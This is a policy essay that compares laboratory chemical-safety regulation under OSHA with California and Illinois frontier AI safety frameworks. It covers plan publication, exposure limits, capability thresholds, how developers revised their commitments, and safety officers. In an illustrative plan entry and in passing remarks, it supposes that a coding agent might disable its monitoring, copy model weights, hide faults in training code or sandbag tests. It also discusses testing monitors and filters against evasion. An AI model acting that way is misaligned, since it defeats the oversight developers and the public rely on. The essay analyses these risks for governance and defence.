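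The lack of training is the easiest gap to fix. Under the Laboratory Standard, employers must teach staff how to detect a release of a chemical, how it can harm them and how to protect themselves. OSHA's *Supporting Statement for the Information Collection Requirements* (2025) explains that safety information only works if people understand it and can act on it. Staff who use an unreleased model every day are the most likely to notice odd behavior, but none of the ten topics requires the developer to teach them what to look for or whom to tell.

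Routine checks matter because safeguards can stop working. A fume hood's fan may fail, and an AI filter may fail because users find a wording that gets past it or engineers change the software around it. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but nothing in the list specifically requires another check three months later.

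That review is also the closest thing to prior approval, but California does not define "extensively" in this section. A developer could still start a major training run, give a model new permissions or switch off a safeguard for an experiment without anyone's approval, unless its own framework required it.

AI law adds some requirements that laboratories don't have. The framework must cover the use of outside assessors and of national and international standards. It must also explain how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models against theft or tampering by its own staff or outsiders. Unlike a stolen chemical, stolen weights can be copied any number of times.

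Most of the missing items could go in a second, more detailed document. Under the University of Kentucky's *Laboratory Specific Chemical Hygiene Plan for Research Laboratories*, each laboratory fills in a plan for its own rooms, procedures and staff to use alongside the university-wide plan. A frontier AI framework resembles the university-wide plan, but the laws don't require anything like the laboratory's own plan, in which the people who do the work write down its particular hazards.

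### Publishing the plan

A large frontier developer must publish its framework, a duty that has no counterpart for laboratories. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure as a simple form of management-based regulation when it is meant to make managers pay more attention to the harm their firm may do. Publication can have that effect here, and it also lets researchers and journalists compare developers. The required justification makes it harder for a company to weaken a promise quietly.

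However, a developer must comply with whatever it publishes, so its lawyers have good reason to prefer vague promises, such as to "apply appropriate safeguards", because it is hard to prove that the company broke them. Publishing a description of a monitoring system could also help people evade it.

California deals with the second problem by allowing redactions. A developer may remove text to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The developer decides what to redact, at least at first, and could call much of a safety plan a trade secret. In Illinois, the auditor may see the unredacted documents, but the audit report the state sees may be redacted. OSHA has a simpler right to see the Chemical Hygiene Plan on request.

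Two documents would help with this too. The developer could publish its commitments in the framework and put operational details in an internal plan, which its staff would use and the regulator could read in full. The public commitments would still need to be specific enough for an outsider to notice when the developer broke one.

### A plan entry for a new coding agent

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and wants all its engineers to use it as a coding agent, a system that writes, runs and changes software with little supervision. The developer could write an entry for the agent in its plan, much as a chemist might write one for tert-butyllithium, a reagent that catches fire in air. The Laboratory Standard applies to tert-butyllithium because it is corrosive. Fire is a physical hazard, which would not by itself bring the reagent under the standard. Employers can choose to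 cover physical hazards as well as health hazards, as NIST's *Chemical Management* does. This order serves as the Chemical Hygiene Plan of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Both entries below are invented, and the numbers only illustrate the level of detail. The chemist's protective clothing mostly follows the University of Kentucky form's entry for reactions that release a lot of heat.

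| Part of the entry | Reagent that ignites in air | New model as a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Transferring up to 20 ml of tert-butyllithium solution by syringe | Letting all engineers use a new model that can edit and run the company's code |
| What could go wrong | The liquid meets air and starts a fire, or burns someone's skin or eyes | The agent disables its monitoring, copies model weights or hides faults in the code that trains the next model |
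| Safer option to consider first | A less reactive reagent | The previous model, or the new one without permission to run code |
| Approval | The head of the laboratory approves each new user and any larger transfer | A senior safety manager outside the product team approves each stage after reading the test results |
| Limits | One bottle in use at a time; nobody works alone | 50 users for two weeks on copies of the code, then 500, then everyone; no access to weights or monitoring software |
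| Protection | Fume hood, dry nitrogen and clamped bottle; flame-resistant coat, goggles, face shield, no synthetic clothing, and gloves that someone has tested against this solution | Computers cut off from the internet; a separate monitoring system that blocks forbidden actions; two people to approve any change to security code |
| Check that it works | Test the hood and the nitrogen supply before each transfer | Stage 200 harmless forbidden actions each week; the monitor must catch at least 190 |
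| Training | Two supervised practice transfers with a harmless liquid | A session on how an agent might evade controls and how to report it |
| When to stop | Smoke, a leak or a jammed syringe | The monitor catches fewer than 190, or the agent really tries to evade a control |
| Emergency response | Leave the hood, use a dry-powder extinguisher or the safety shower, call for help | Withdraw the agent's permissions, save the logs, review its recent code and decide whether the law requires a report |
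| When to rewrite the entry | A change in quantity, solvent or equipment, or any fire | Further training, new tools or permissions, or any emergency stop |

The chemist's entry limits the quantity of reagent because a small amount can only make a small fire. The entry for the AI agent limits its permissions, because the danger from an agent depends more on what it can reach. It also calls for adding users gradually, because a problem is easier to contain when 50 engineers discover it than when the whole company does at once.

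The weekly check must include enough staged actions to reveal a bad monitor. Suppose the plan requires the monitor to catch 95 per cent of forbidden actions, but it catches only 90 per cent. If staff staged 20 actions and required it to catch 19, it would pass by luck about 39 per cent of the time. With 200 actions and a pass mark of 190, it would pass only about 1 per cent of the time, assuming that its failures are independent. Even a large test covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that the staff thought to stage.

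The people who supervise the agent also need checking. Coglianese and Crum describe a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't work out what she was, and the person supposed to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone. An AI developer that relies on engineers to review the agent's code should therefore plant a few faults in that code and check whether the engineers notice them.

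The review of recent code is adapted from the US food safety rules that Coglianese and Lazer describe. When a control fails, a meat plant must correct the cause, prevent a recurrence, and keep any affected food off the market. Code that the agent wrote while its monitor was failing may already be running, so the developer should check all the code the agent has written since the monitor last passed a test.

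An entry like this would make the framework topic on internal use more concrete, including the risk that a model evades oversight. If the agent used deception to get around its controls in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer would also have to report a critical safety incident. Illinois gives the developer 72 hours to report after it has good reason to believe an incident has occurred.

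### Plans copied from a form

Experienced people would need much longer than a day to write entries like this for every important hazard. OSHA assumes that a laboratory supervisor takes eight hours to write a whole Chemical Hygiene Plan and half an hour a year to update it. At the agency's figure of $80.46 an hour for pay and benefits, a new plan costs about $644 and each update about $40.

OSHA made these estimates to calculate the paperwork burden and did not measure how long plans take. The average includes tens of thousands of secondary schools, where the chemistry is presumably simple, and agencies generally leave out time a business would spend anyway. Even so, half an hour is barely enough to reread a plan, and the rule also requires the employer to evaluate whether it is effective. If OSHA's estimate is roughly right, many annual reviews must be formalities.

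The University of Kentucky form shows how someone could finish a plan quickly. In the section on operations that need prior approval, the head of the laboratory can tick a box stating that there are none. The record of the annual review is a date and two signatures. If the laboratory has no Chemical Hygiene Officer, its head takes that role too and could provide both signatures. For work with liquid chemicals, the form's instruction is "Compatible gloves required", and the laboratory has to find out which gloves are compatible. The university's annual inspection checks that the laboratory has completed its review and documented its training.

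A form is still useful because it reminds busy chemists of subjects that are easy to forget. This one also includes a warning that its table of hazards does not replace the laboratory's own procedures. We can't tell from it how many laboratories tick the box without thinking. For AI, a regulator could keep the form but require a written reason whenever a developer answers "none".

Developers may also copy from one another. California requires them to describe how they incorporate the industry's agreed best practices, which is sensible but gives them ready-made text to copy. Readers can find what one plan omits by comparing it with the others, but they will find it much harder to notice a hazard that every plan omits.

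### The poisoning at Dartmouth

On 14 August 1996 Karen Wetterhahn, a chemistry professor at Dartmouth College and an expert on toxic metals, spilled a drop or two of dimethylmercury on her glove. *The Trembling Edge of Science*, Endicott's 1998 article in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, describes her precautions. She worked in a fume hood and wore a laboratory coat, goggles and disposable latex gloves. A colleague had chilled the vial to reduce the vapour. After the spill she took off the gloves and washed her hands.

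Five months later she was slurring her speech and walking into walls. The mercury in her blood was 80 times the toxic threshold. Treatment failed, and she died on 8 June 1997.

Dimethylmercury's safety data sheets warned that it passed easily through skin and that even small doses could be lethal. Wetterhahn's colleague Kent Sugden told Endicott that everyone knew it was bad but "No one knew it was this bad." The two took the known danger seriously enough to try a safer mercury salt first, and Wetterhahn turned to dimethylmercury only when the results puzzled her. Her test with it later showed that the salt had been accurate enough.

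Chemists did not know which gloves would protect them from dimethylmercury. One supplier's data sheet recommended rubber gloves, the manufacturer recommended neoprene, and a third company recommended "chemically impervious gloves", which do not exist. According to Michael Blayney, Dartmouth's safety director, nobody had tested any glove against the compound. When the college arranged tests after the diagnosis, dimethylmercury went through latex in 15 seconds or less. OSHA's *Dimethylmercury* (1998), a warning to laboratories, reports that neoprene also failed almost instantly, so the manufacturer's advice would not have protected her. A laminated plastic glove lasted at least four hours.

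According to *Dartmouth Faces Fine Of $13,500* (Eddy, 1997), OSHA proposed a $13,500 fine for three alleged serious violations: inadequate training about the limits of gloves, the choice of an unsuitable glove, and deficiencies in the Chemical Hygiene Plan. Blayney replied that the college had met OSHA's requirements. OSHA seems to have reduced the fine, since Endicott gives it as $9,000. Endicott adds that OSHA required Dartmouth to hire a Chemical Hygiene Officer.

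The exact wording of the citation is difficult to recover. *OSHA materials on Karen Wetterhahn's mercury exposure*, a discussion on a mailing list for chemical safety specialists, includes a reply by Klane (2022) to a magazine editor who had asked OSHA for its file and learned that the agency had destroyed it. In the same discussion, Rossol (2022) counted six citations, two of them under the Laboratory Standard. Another member wrote that OSHA had cited the plan as not capable of protecting employees. If that is correct, OSHA enforced the rule's test of adequacy, but only after someone had died.

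Experts still disagree about whether a better plan could have saved her. Endicott concludes that it could not, given what anyone knew at the time. Rossol, who was already training people to choose gloves in 1996, objects that standard tests for chemicals passing through gloves existed by then, and that a glove manufacturer had warned that examination gloves did not protect against chemicals. Stuart (2022) recalls an OSHA presentation suggesting that laminated gloves were the only appropriate choice even then. Rossol and Stuart were writing from memory 25 years later, and neither cites a dimethylmercury test done before the accident.

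However, Rossol's objection has force even if no such test existed. The plan could have included a rule that a glove must be assumed to give no protection until someone has tested it against the chemical in use. The lack of data would then have been a reason to stop and order a test, as Dartmouth did within months once it saw the need.

AI developers could adopt the same rule. For each safeguard, the plan could record which model the developer tested it on and when. A developer that has tested a filter only on the previous model should treat the new model as having no filter.

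### What to assume about an untested model

The Laboratory Standard follows similar reasoning when it requires employers to presume that unknown by-products are hazardous. This rule fits a new AI model better than it fits Wetterhahn's case. It would not have helped her, because she knew what was in the vial.

Applied to AI, the rule would require a developer to treat a new model as if it had crossed the highest capability threshold in its framework. The developer would apply the strictest safeguards from the first internal use and could relax them once its tests justified it. This would give companies a reason to test early.

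The main argument against this is the amount of work it takes. One of Wetterhahn's colleagues, David Lemal, told Endicott that chemists should treat every new substance as dangerous, but Sugden pointed out that someone who uses a thousand chemicals a year would never do any science if they had to work out the right protection for each. A frontier developer releases few major models but may produce many experimental versions. It would be unreasonable to repeat the full assessment for each one, so the plan should specify how small a change must be for a new version to rely on the test results of the version it was made from.

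Constant warnings also lose their effect. The Dartmouth chemists complained that safety data sheets made everything sound dire, including table salt, and that scientists had started to discount the warnings. If an AI developer kept every model under maximum precautions, its staff would probably look for ways around them. The plan should therefore list the tests a model must pass to end the presumption that it is hazardous. A model that passes may still show a harmful ability when given different instructions or tools, so the developer should be ready to reinstate the safeguards.

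### When to revise the plan

California and Illinois require a review of the framework at least once a year, the same interval that OSHA set for laboratories. But AI models change much more in a year than a bottle of acid does. METR, which evaluates AI models, has found that the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate doubles within months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involve software.

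If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles about 3.3 times in a year, a roughly tenfold increase. A developer that wrote its coding agent entry for a model that could do one day's work might have a model that could do two working weeks' work by the next annual review. An engineer might read everything the first model produced in a task but only skim the output of the second. Longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous, and the trend may slow, but a year is too long to leave such an entry unrevised. Even with quarterly reviews, task length would grow by almost 80 per cent between reviews.

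It makes more sense to tie revisions to events, with the annual review as a backstop. The Laboratory Standard already requires employers to inform staff before any assignment involving a new kind of exposure. Similarly, Coglianese and Crum describe White House budget office guidance for federal agencies that use AI, which called for testing at least once a year and after significant changes to the system or its conditions of use. The office issued that guidance in response to an executive order that President Trump has since rescinded.

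In California, the framework must describe how the developer updates it, "including any criteria that trigger updates". The developer chooses those criteria, and the wording may even allow it to have none. A drafter could require every plan to include at least these:

- a new model, or further training that raises a model's score on a dangerous-capability test by a set amount;
- new tools or permissions for a model, or a large increase in the number of people using it;
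- a safeguard that fails its routine check;
- an incident at this developer, or a published one at another;
- published research showing how to defeat a safeguard that the developer uses.

The last of these would have mattered for dimethylmercury. Blayney and two colleagues published the results of the glove tests in May 1997. A laboratory that had just finished its annual review could have kept using latex gloves until the following spring and still met the deadline for its next review.

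Each trigger also needs a rule for what happens until the review is finished. The safest rule is to suspend the affected use until the responsible person confirms that the old entry still fits or approves a new one. Developers will be tempted to dismiss changes as too small to count, so the triggers should refer to things an inspector can verify, such as test scores and numbers of users. Too many triggers would reduce the reviews to signing forms, as can already happen with annual reviews in laboratories, so the developer should have to review only the entries that an event affects.

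The duty to publish material changes within 30 days could discourage frequent revision, because a developer might put off a useful correction to avoid justifying it in public. If the detailed entries are in an internal plan, staff can correct them the same day. The developer would then need to publish a new framework only when it changed a commitment or a trigger.

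## Setting limits that the plan must meet

A Chemical Hygiene Plan has to keep exposures below OSHA's limits, but the California and Illinois laws set no similar test for AI developers. A developer can comply by describing a weak approach and following it. The lack of such a test is the largest legal difference between the two systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks.

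### How an exposure limit works

Toluene is a solvent found in paints and thinners. OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits*, a set of tables comparing federal limits with others, gives three limits for it. A worker's average exposure over an eight-hour shift may not exceed 200 parts per million (ppm) of air. The concentration may not exceed 300 ppm at any point in the shift, except for a peak of up to 500 ppm lasting no more than 10 minutes. The average limits the total dose, and the other two limits prevent a worker from getting most of it at once.

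Suppose a technician works four hours in air with 240 ppm of toluene and four hours in air with 100 ppm. The average is (4 × 240 + 4 × 100) ÷ 8, or 170 ppm, which is legal. If the technician instead spends seven hours at 240 ppm and one at 100 ppm, the average rises to 222.5 ppm and the employer has broken the law. An inspector can establish the violation with an air sampler and a clock, without judging the plan.

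However, 170 ppm is legal only under the federal limit. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, recommends a lower limit. So does the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private scientific association. Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, enforces the lowest limit of the four.

| Body | Average limit for toluene | Status |
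|---|---|---|
| OSHA | 200 ppm | Federal law |
| NIOSH | 100 ppm | Recommendation |
| ACGIH | 20 ppm | Recommendation |
| Cal/OSHA | 10 ppm | Law in California |

OSHA's limit matches the one ACGIH recommended in 1968, according to a Cal/OSHA draft (2008). The limit is based on evidence of liver damage and effects on behaviour and the nervous system. ACGIH later lowered its own limit to protect workers from subtle changes in colour vision and possible miscarriages.

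OSHA acknowledges that many of its limits are inadequate and recommends that employers consider the stricter limits from other bodies. Yet under the Code of Federal Regulations, a laboratory must tell its staff about recommended limits only for chemicals that have no OSHA limit. Its training on toluene can therefore give only OSHA's limit of 200 ppm, although the safety data sheet must also list ACGIH's lower one.

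The Laboratory Standard's second test is that the plan must be capable of protecting employees from health hazards. An inspector could argue that a plan allowing 170 ppm of toluene fails that test. Both tests are worth copying, because a general duty can still apply when a specific limit has become too weak.

### How the limits went out of date

Most of the federal limits date from 1971. Congress had given OSHA, then a new agency, two years to adopt existing standards without its usual procedures, as OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) explains. OSHA took about 400 limits from ACGIH's 1968 list and about 25 from another standards body. Congress expected OSHA to keep improving the limits, but about 95 per cent had not changed by 2015, according to a trade magazine report, ISHN's *OSHA* (2015).

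OSHA tried to update its exposure limits in 1989 with a single rule that lowered them for 212 substances and added limits for 164 more. The limit for toluene would have fallen to 100 ppm, according to NIOSH's *Toluene*. OSHA estimated that the whole rule would prevent an average of 683 deaths a year.

Industry groups and unions sued, the unions partly because they thought some of the new limits were too weak. They challenged 23 of the rule's 428 limits, but in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down all 428. The court held that OSHA had not shown that existing exposure to each substance posed a significant risk, or that each industry could meet the new limits.

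The requirement to show significant risk came from a 1980 Supreme Court case about benzene. OSHA had found that benzene causes leukaemia and that no exposure was known to be safe, so it set the lowest limit that industry could meet. The Court ruled that OSHA must first show that workers faced a significant risk under the old limit. It gave a one in 1,000 chance of death as an example of a risk that a reasonable person might consider significant. OSHA has since used one extra death per 1,000 workers, over a 45-year working life, as a benchmark for a clearly significant risk.

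After losing in 1992, OSHA tried again with a shorter list of 60 substances. It narrowed the list to 20 and then to seven, studied the seven for several years, and issued no rule. Exposure to some of them had fallen, and analyzing others would have taken too much of the agency's resources.

A legislature regulating AI should decide in advance how much evidence a regulator needs to change a limit. If the regulator must prove in detail that each change is necessary, the first limits may last for decades, but if it needs hardly any evidence, developers will have little protection against arbitrary decisions.

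### What a limit for AI could measure

An exposure limit depends on a measurable quantity and some knowledge of its effects on the body. Frontier AI has no agreed unit of danger. A law could instead set a threshold for a model's abilities, a minimum strength for its safeguards, or a ceiling on the estimated risk.

**Capability thresholds.** METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies and describes capability thresholds as a common element. These are levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. They resemble OSHA's action levels more than its exposure limits, because crossing one is legal but obliges the developer to do more.

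OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has a High and a Critical threshold. If a model reaches High, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

Developers test for dangerous abilities by giving the model tasks. A model that fails easy tasks is probably below the threshold, but passing them doesn't show that it is above. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. The company could therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, though the tests did not establish that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

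The same problem affects other abilities. Also in February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

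Results also depend on how hard the tester tries. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. A model might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging as a subject of continuing research.

Capability thresholds can still be useful despite these difficulties, but it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. If a regulator had to prove that a model had crossed a threshold, it would often fail, much as OSHA did in 1992. A law could instead require the developer to show that the model is below the threshold. OpenAI applied the same reasoning in its announcement about Astra, acting because it could not rule out the danger.

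**Safeguard strength.** A law could also set a minimum standard for the developer's defences. RAND, a US research organisation, has already defined a scale of security levels for protecting model weights from theft, which goes up to protection against the most capable state attackers. In April 2026 Google DeepMind adopted a standard it calls Security Level 2+. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, this adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's Level 2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends roughly Level 4 for the whole industry once models can help expert teams develop new biological weapons.

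A legal minimum could be higher than what any company has achieved. In 1981 a federal appeals court ruled that OSHA may set limits nobody has yet met, if there is substantial evidence that companies making a serious effort could develop the technology. A legislature could treat Level 4 the same way and give developers a deadline. Level 5 is different, because RAND has called it "currently not possible" and expects companies would need help from the national security community to reach it.

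A minimum standard for the filters that block dangerous requests is harder to set. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a filter and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures and share methods that work, so such a test can make a filter look safer than it is.

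Anthropic promises, without giving a number, that its filters will be at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers. A law could similarly require each new filter to do at least as well as the old one against the same attacks. The regulator would need to keep adding attacks, or developers would end up building filters that stop only the old ones.

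**A ceiling on risk** would be the closest equivalent to the reasoning behind an exposure limit. OSHA had data linking exposure to disease, so it could calculate, for instance, that 45 years of work in air containing 5 micrograms of hexavalent chromium per cubic metre would cause more than 10 lung cancers per 1,000 workers.

Nobody has equivalent data for AI catastrophes. If a law limited each developer's chance of causing one to 1 in 10,000 a year, ten developers would need about 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they met the limit on average. A developer could instead estimate the risk from its parts, such as how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model would help them and how often the safeguards would fail. But it would have to guess at several of these, and errors in the same direction would multiply.

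A numerical ceiling can still be a useful target, because it requires a developer to state its assumptions, which others can then challenge. It would be a poor basis for a fine, since two honest experts' estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred. Of the three approaches, minimum security for model weights is the best candidate for a fixed requirement today. Capability thresholds are better used to trigger further duties.

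### How developers have changed their own limits

For now, each developer sets its own limits and can change them. Anthropic originally committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI. As late as May 2025, Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

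Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says that, on its own, it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations. Its main reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also cites the ambiguous test results, the US political climate and the difficulty of meeting the highest security levels without outside help.

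In the current version, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe. In the first case, it would delay until it could make such a case for its own model, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. These conditions are hard for an outsider to check, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether they are met.

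Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if others made no similar commitments. That is a fair reply to anyone who thought the old promise was unbreakable, but it also shows why a voluntary promise is a poor substitute for a legal limit.

Some of Anthropic's earlier changes were more technical. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval made teams test often instead of testing well. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because tests fixed in advance could miss new risks and its most accurate tests kept changing. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop. It argued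 that the few employees able to steal a model did not add much to the risks in question.

The threshold for automated AI research has been especially unstable. Anthropic clarified it in April 2026 and revised it again in July. A model now reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could plausibly account for a doubling in the rate of progress. Under the second test, if progress in a normal year were equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

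Under the July wording, AI could speed up research dramatically without meeting the second test if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall rate constant. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a constant rate would not show. But AI might already be doing most of the research in that case, which matters for other reasons, such as whether people can still check the work. Before copying a company's threshold, a legislature should ask whether it shares the company's purpose.

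OpenAI also loosened its limits with rivals in mind. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it could release high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. It also removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, planning to address it through usage rules and monitoring for misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz's critique, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warns that OpenAI's list of changes is incomplete, so finding out what the company dropped requires comparing the two versions.

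Google DeepMind's latest change went in the other direction. The company has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*. Google DeepMind (2025) said the September 2025 version sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest controls. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels", which trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

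ARI says that all three companies have walked back or worked around their commitments over the past two years. That description fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's changes better than Google DeepMind's latest revision. Some of the looser wording also replaced tests that had stopped working. Changes that depend on what rivals do should worry a legislator most, because each company can point to another as its reason for accepting more risk.

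A legal limit would weaken that excuse by binding rivals too, but could not fully remove it, because developers in other countries might not have to comply. Anthropic itself says the best way to implement its industry recommendations would probably be for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety case is adequate, with similar rules in different countries.

### Who should set the limits

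*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier AI systems safe and secure. Regulators and third parties would closely supervise how developers met these principles, while governments urgently built up expertise. More specific rules would follow as knowledge improved, though a few requirements could be specific from the start.

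Their case depends on the assumptions that safety practices are still at an early stage, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators can judge whether a company's practices are adequate more easily than they can write detailed rules. They want close supervision because they also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They accept that more detailed rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

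The first two assumptions fit the evidence from 2026 well, since even the companies keep changing their tests. The assumption about regulators is less certain, because judging a safety case takes much the same expertise as writing a good rule, and a regulator without it may simply accept what the developer says. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles cost more to enforce and give companies less certainty.

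Still, a legislature could add a general principle that the state laws lack, by requiring each framework to be "capable of keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level". This would be modelled on the Laboratory Standard's duty to have a plan capable of protecting employees. It would be difficult to decide what level of risk is acceptable and who should make that decision.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, leaves much of that decision to the developer. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to set criteria for acceptable risk, normally using measurable levels of capability, and to apply them with a safety margin. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

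This is stronger than a duty to describe an approach, because the company has to reach a conclusion and act on it. The weakness is that a company eager to release a model writes the criteria for its own decision. The safety margin could also cause legal trouble if a US regulator adopted it. OSHA used safety factors to set some of its 1989 limits, and the appeals court rejected those limits partly because the agency had not explained how it chose the factors. A US statute should therefore expressly allow safety margins and say how the regulator must justify them.

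ARI wants the federal government to set the standard. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from August 2026, would have a regulator set minimum standards for developers' frameworks in five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive cyber abilities;
- automated AI research;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control over AI systems.

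The list includes manipulation, which is close to a risk that OpenAI removed from its framework. For each risk, a developer would have to state the thresholds at which it must act and explain why its tests are good enough. The regulator would update the standards on a fixed cycle, using evidence from companies, government and independent researchers. If one developer proved that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of all developers.

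ARI's floor could rise but not fall. Technical requirements could loosen as safety methods improved, but only if the public kept at least the same margin of safety. This would stop the regulator from giving in to pressure from companies, as the companies have given in to pressure from one another. However, applying the rule would require comparing safety margins over time, which is hard when nobody can measure the risk well. A regulator that could not lower a standard it had set too high might also set its first standards low. And a developer might avoid demonstrating a costly safeguard if the government would then require it.

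The pause that Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026 avoids the problems of measuring capability, because anyone can check compliance from the dates. The pause would give the developer and the government time to find dangers, but its end would not mean that the model was safe. If the government could also block a release, as Amodei suggests, it would still need a standard for deciding when to do so.

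The US government has already intervened without a published standard. According to ARI, the Trump administration in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models in June 2026, and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI says the administration regularly prevents releases under "unspecified criteria". If that is right, developers may face unwritten limits that they can't plan for, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply those limits fairly. ARI would allow emergency orders to halt development or release, but an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

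### Whether limits would freeze immature science

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and says the field lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill. It neither supports nor opposes particular legislation, but it advises policymakers to make thresholds adaptable, so that they can replace the measure a threshold uses as well as change its value.

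Anthropic's experience supports this advice. A law that copied Anthropic's September 2023 policy would have required tests that the company abandoned 13 months later. Anthropic also now considers a fixed list of safeguards for future models "overly rigid", and prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue about the risk. If a legislature wrote today's tests into a statute, developers might spend their time passing them instead of using more informative ones.

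The federal limit for toluene has fallen badly behind the science, but California has lowered its limit for the same chemical. Cal/OSHA's limit was 50 ppm in 2008, when the agency was considering a reduction to 20 ppm, and by 2021 it was 10 ppm. California, like federal OSHA, has to consider risk and feasibility when it sets limits. A numerical limit can therefore keep up with the science if the agency has a workable way to change it.

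For AI, the legislature could set the aim in the statute and let an expert agency choose the tests and thresholds. The agency would publish its evidence and review each test at least every six months, or sooner if models began to pass it easily. Courts could check that the agency had a reasonable basis for a change without imposing the demand for detailed proof that defeated OSHA's 1989 update.

Each test could also have an expiry date, so that an old one did not stay in force only because nobody had replaced it. The law would then need a default for when the agency misses that date. If the requirement lapsed, developers would gain from delaying the replacement. A safer default would be to presume that every new model is above the threshold until its developer shows otherwise, which would give developers a reason to help the agency finish the new test on time.

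## Appointing an officer with the power to act

Someone has to keep a plan up to date and make sure that people follow it. In a laboratory, much of this work falls to the Chemical Hygiene Officer. The Laboratory Standard does not give the officer the power to shut down a dangerous experiment.

### What the rule asks of the officer

The Code of Federal Regulations requires the officer to be an employee qualified "by training or experience" to give technical guidance on the plan. The rule does not require a degree, a certificate or a minimum number of years in the field. It leaves the officer's rank and job description to the employer, so the officer may be a vice-president or a technician with other duties. It does not set the officer's reporting line or protect an officer who gives unwelcome advice.

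The word "employee" does limit whom a laboratory can appoint. In November 2007 a consulting engineer asked whether a laboratory could appoint an outsider. OSHA (2008) replied that it could not, because the standard defines an employee as someone who works in the laboratory and may be exposed to its chemicals. A consultant may still help write and run the plan.

OSHA's letter relies on the definition and gives no policy reason for it, but a sensible one is that someone who works on site sees what people do when no inspector is there, and shares the danger. However, the employer pays the officer, who may need to criticise its work. An AI developer's safety officer would have the same divided loyalty but no special exposure to the hazard. The argument for an insider is therefore weaker in AI, though still considerable, because an outsider would struggle to keep up with a company that changes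 its models every few weeks.

The rule's non-binding appendix describes a much bigger job. There the officer writes and revises the plan, monitors how staff buy, use and dispose of chemicals, inspects laboratories regularly and sends detailed reports to the administration. The officer still depends on someone else to get problems fixed, because it is the head of the department who meets the laboratory supervisors and makes sure that they correct any violations.

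### The explosion at Texas Tech

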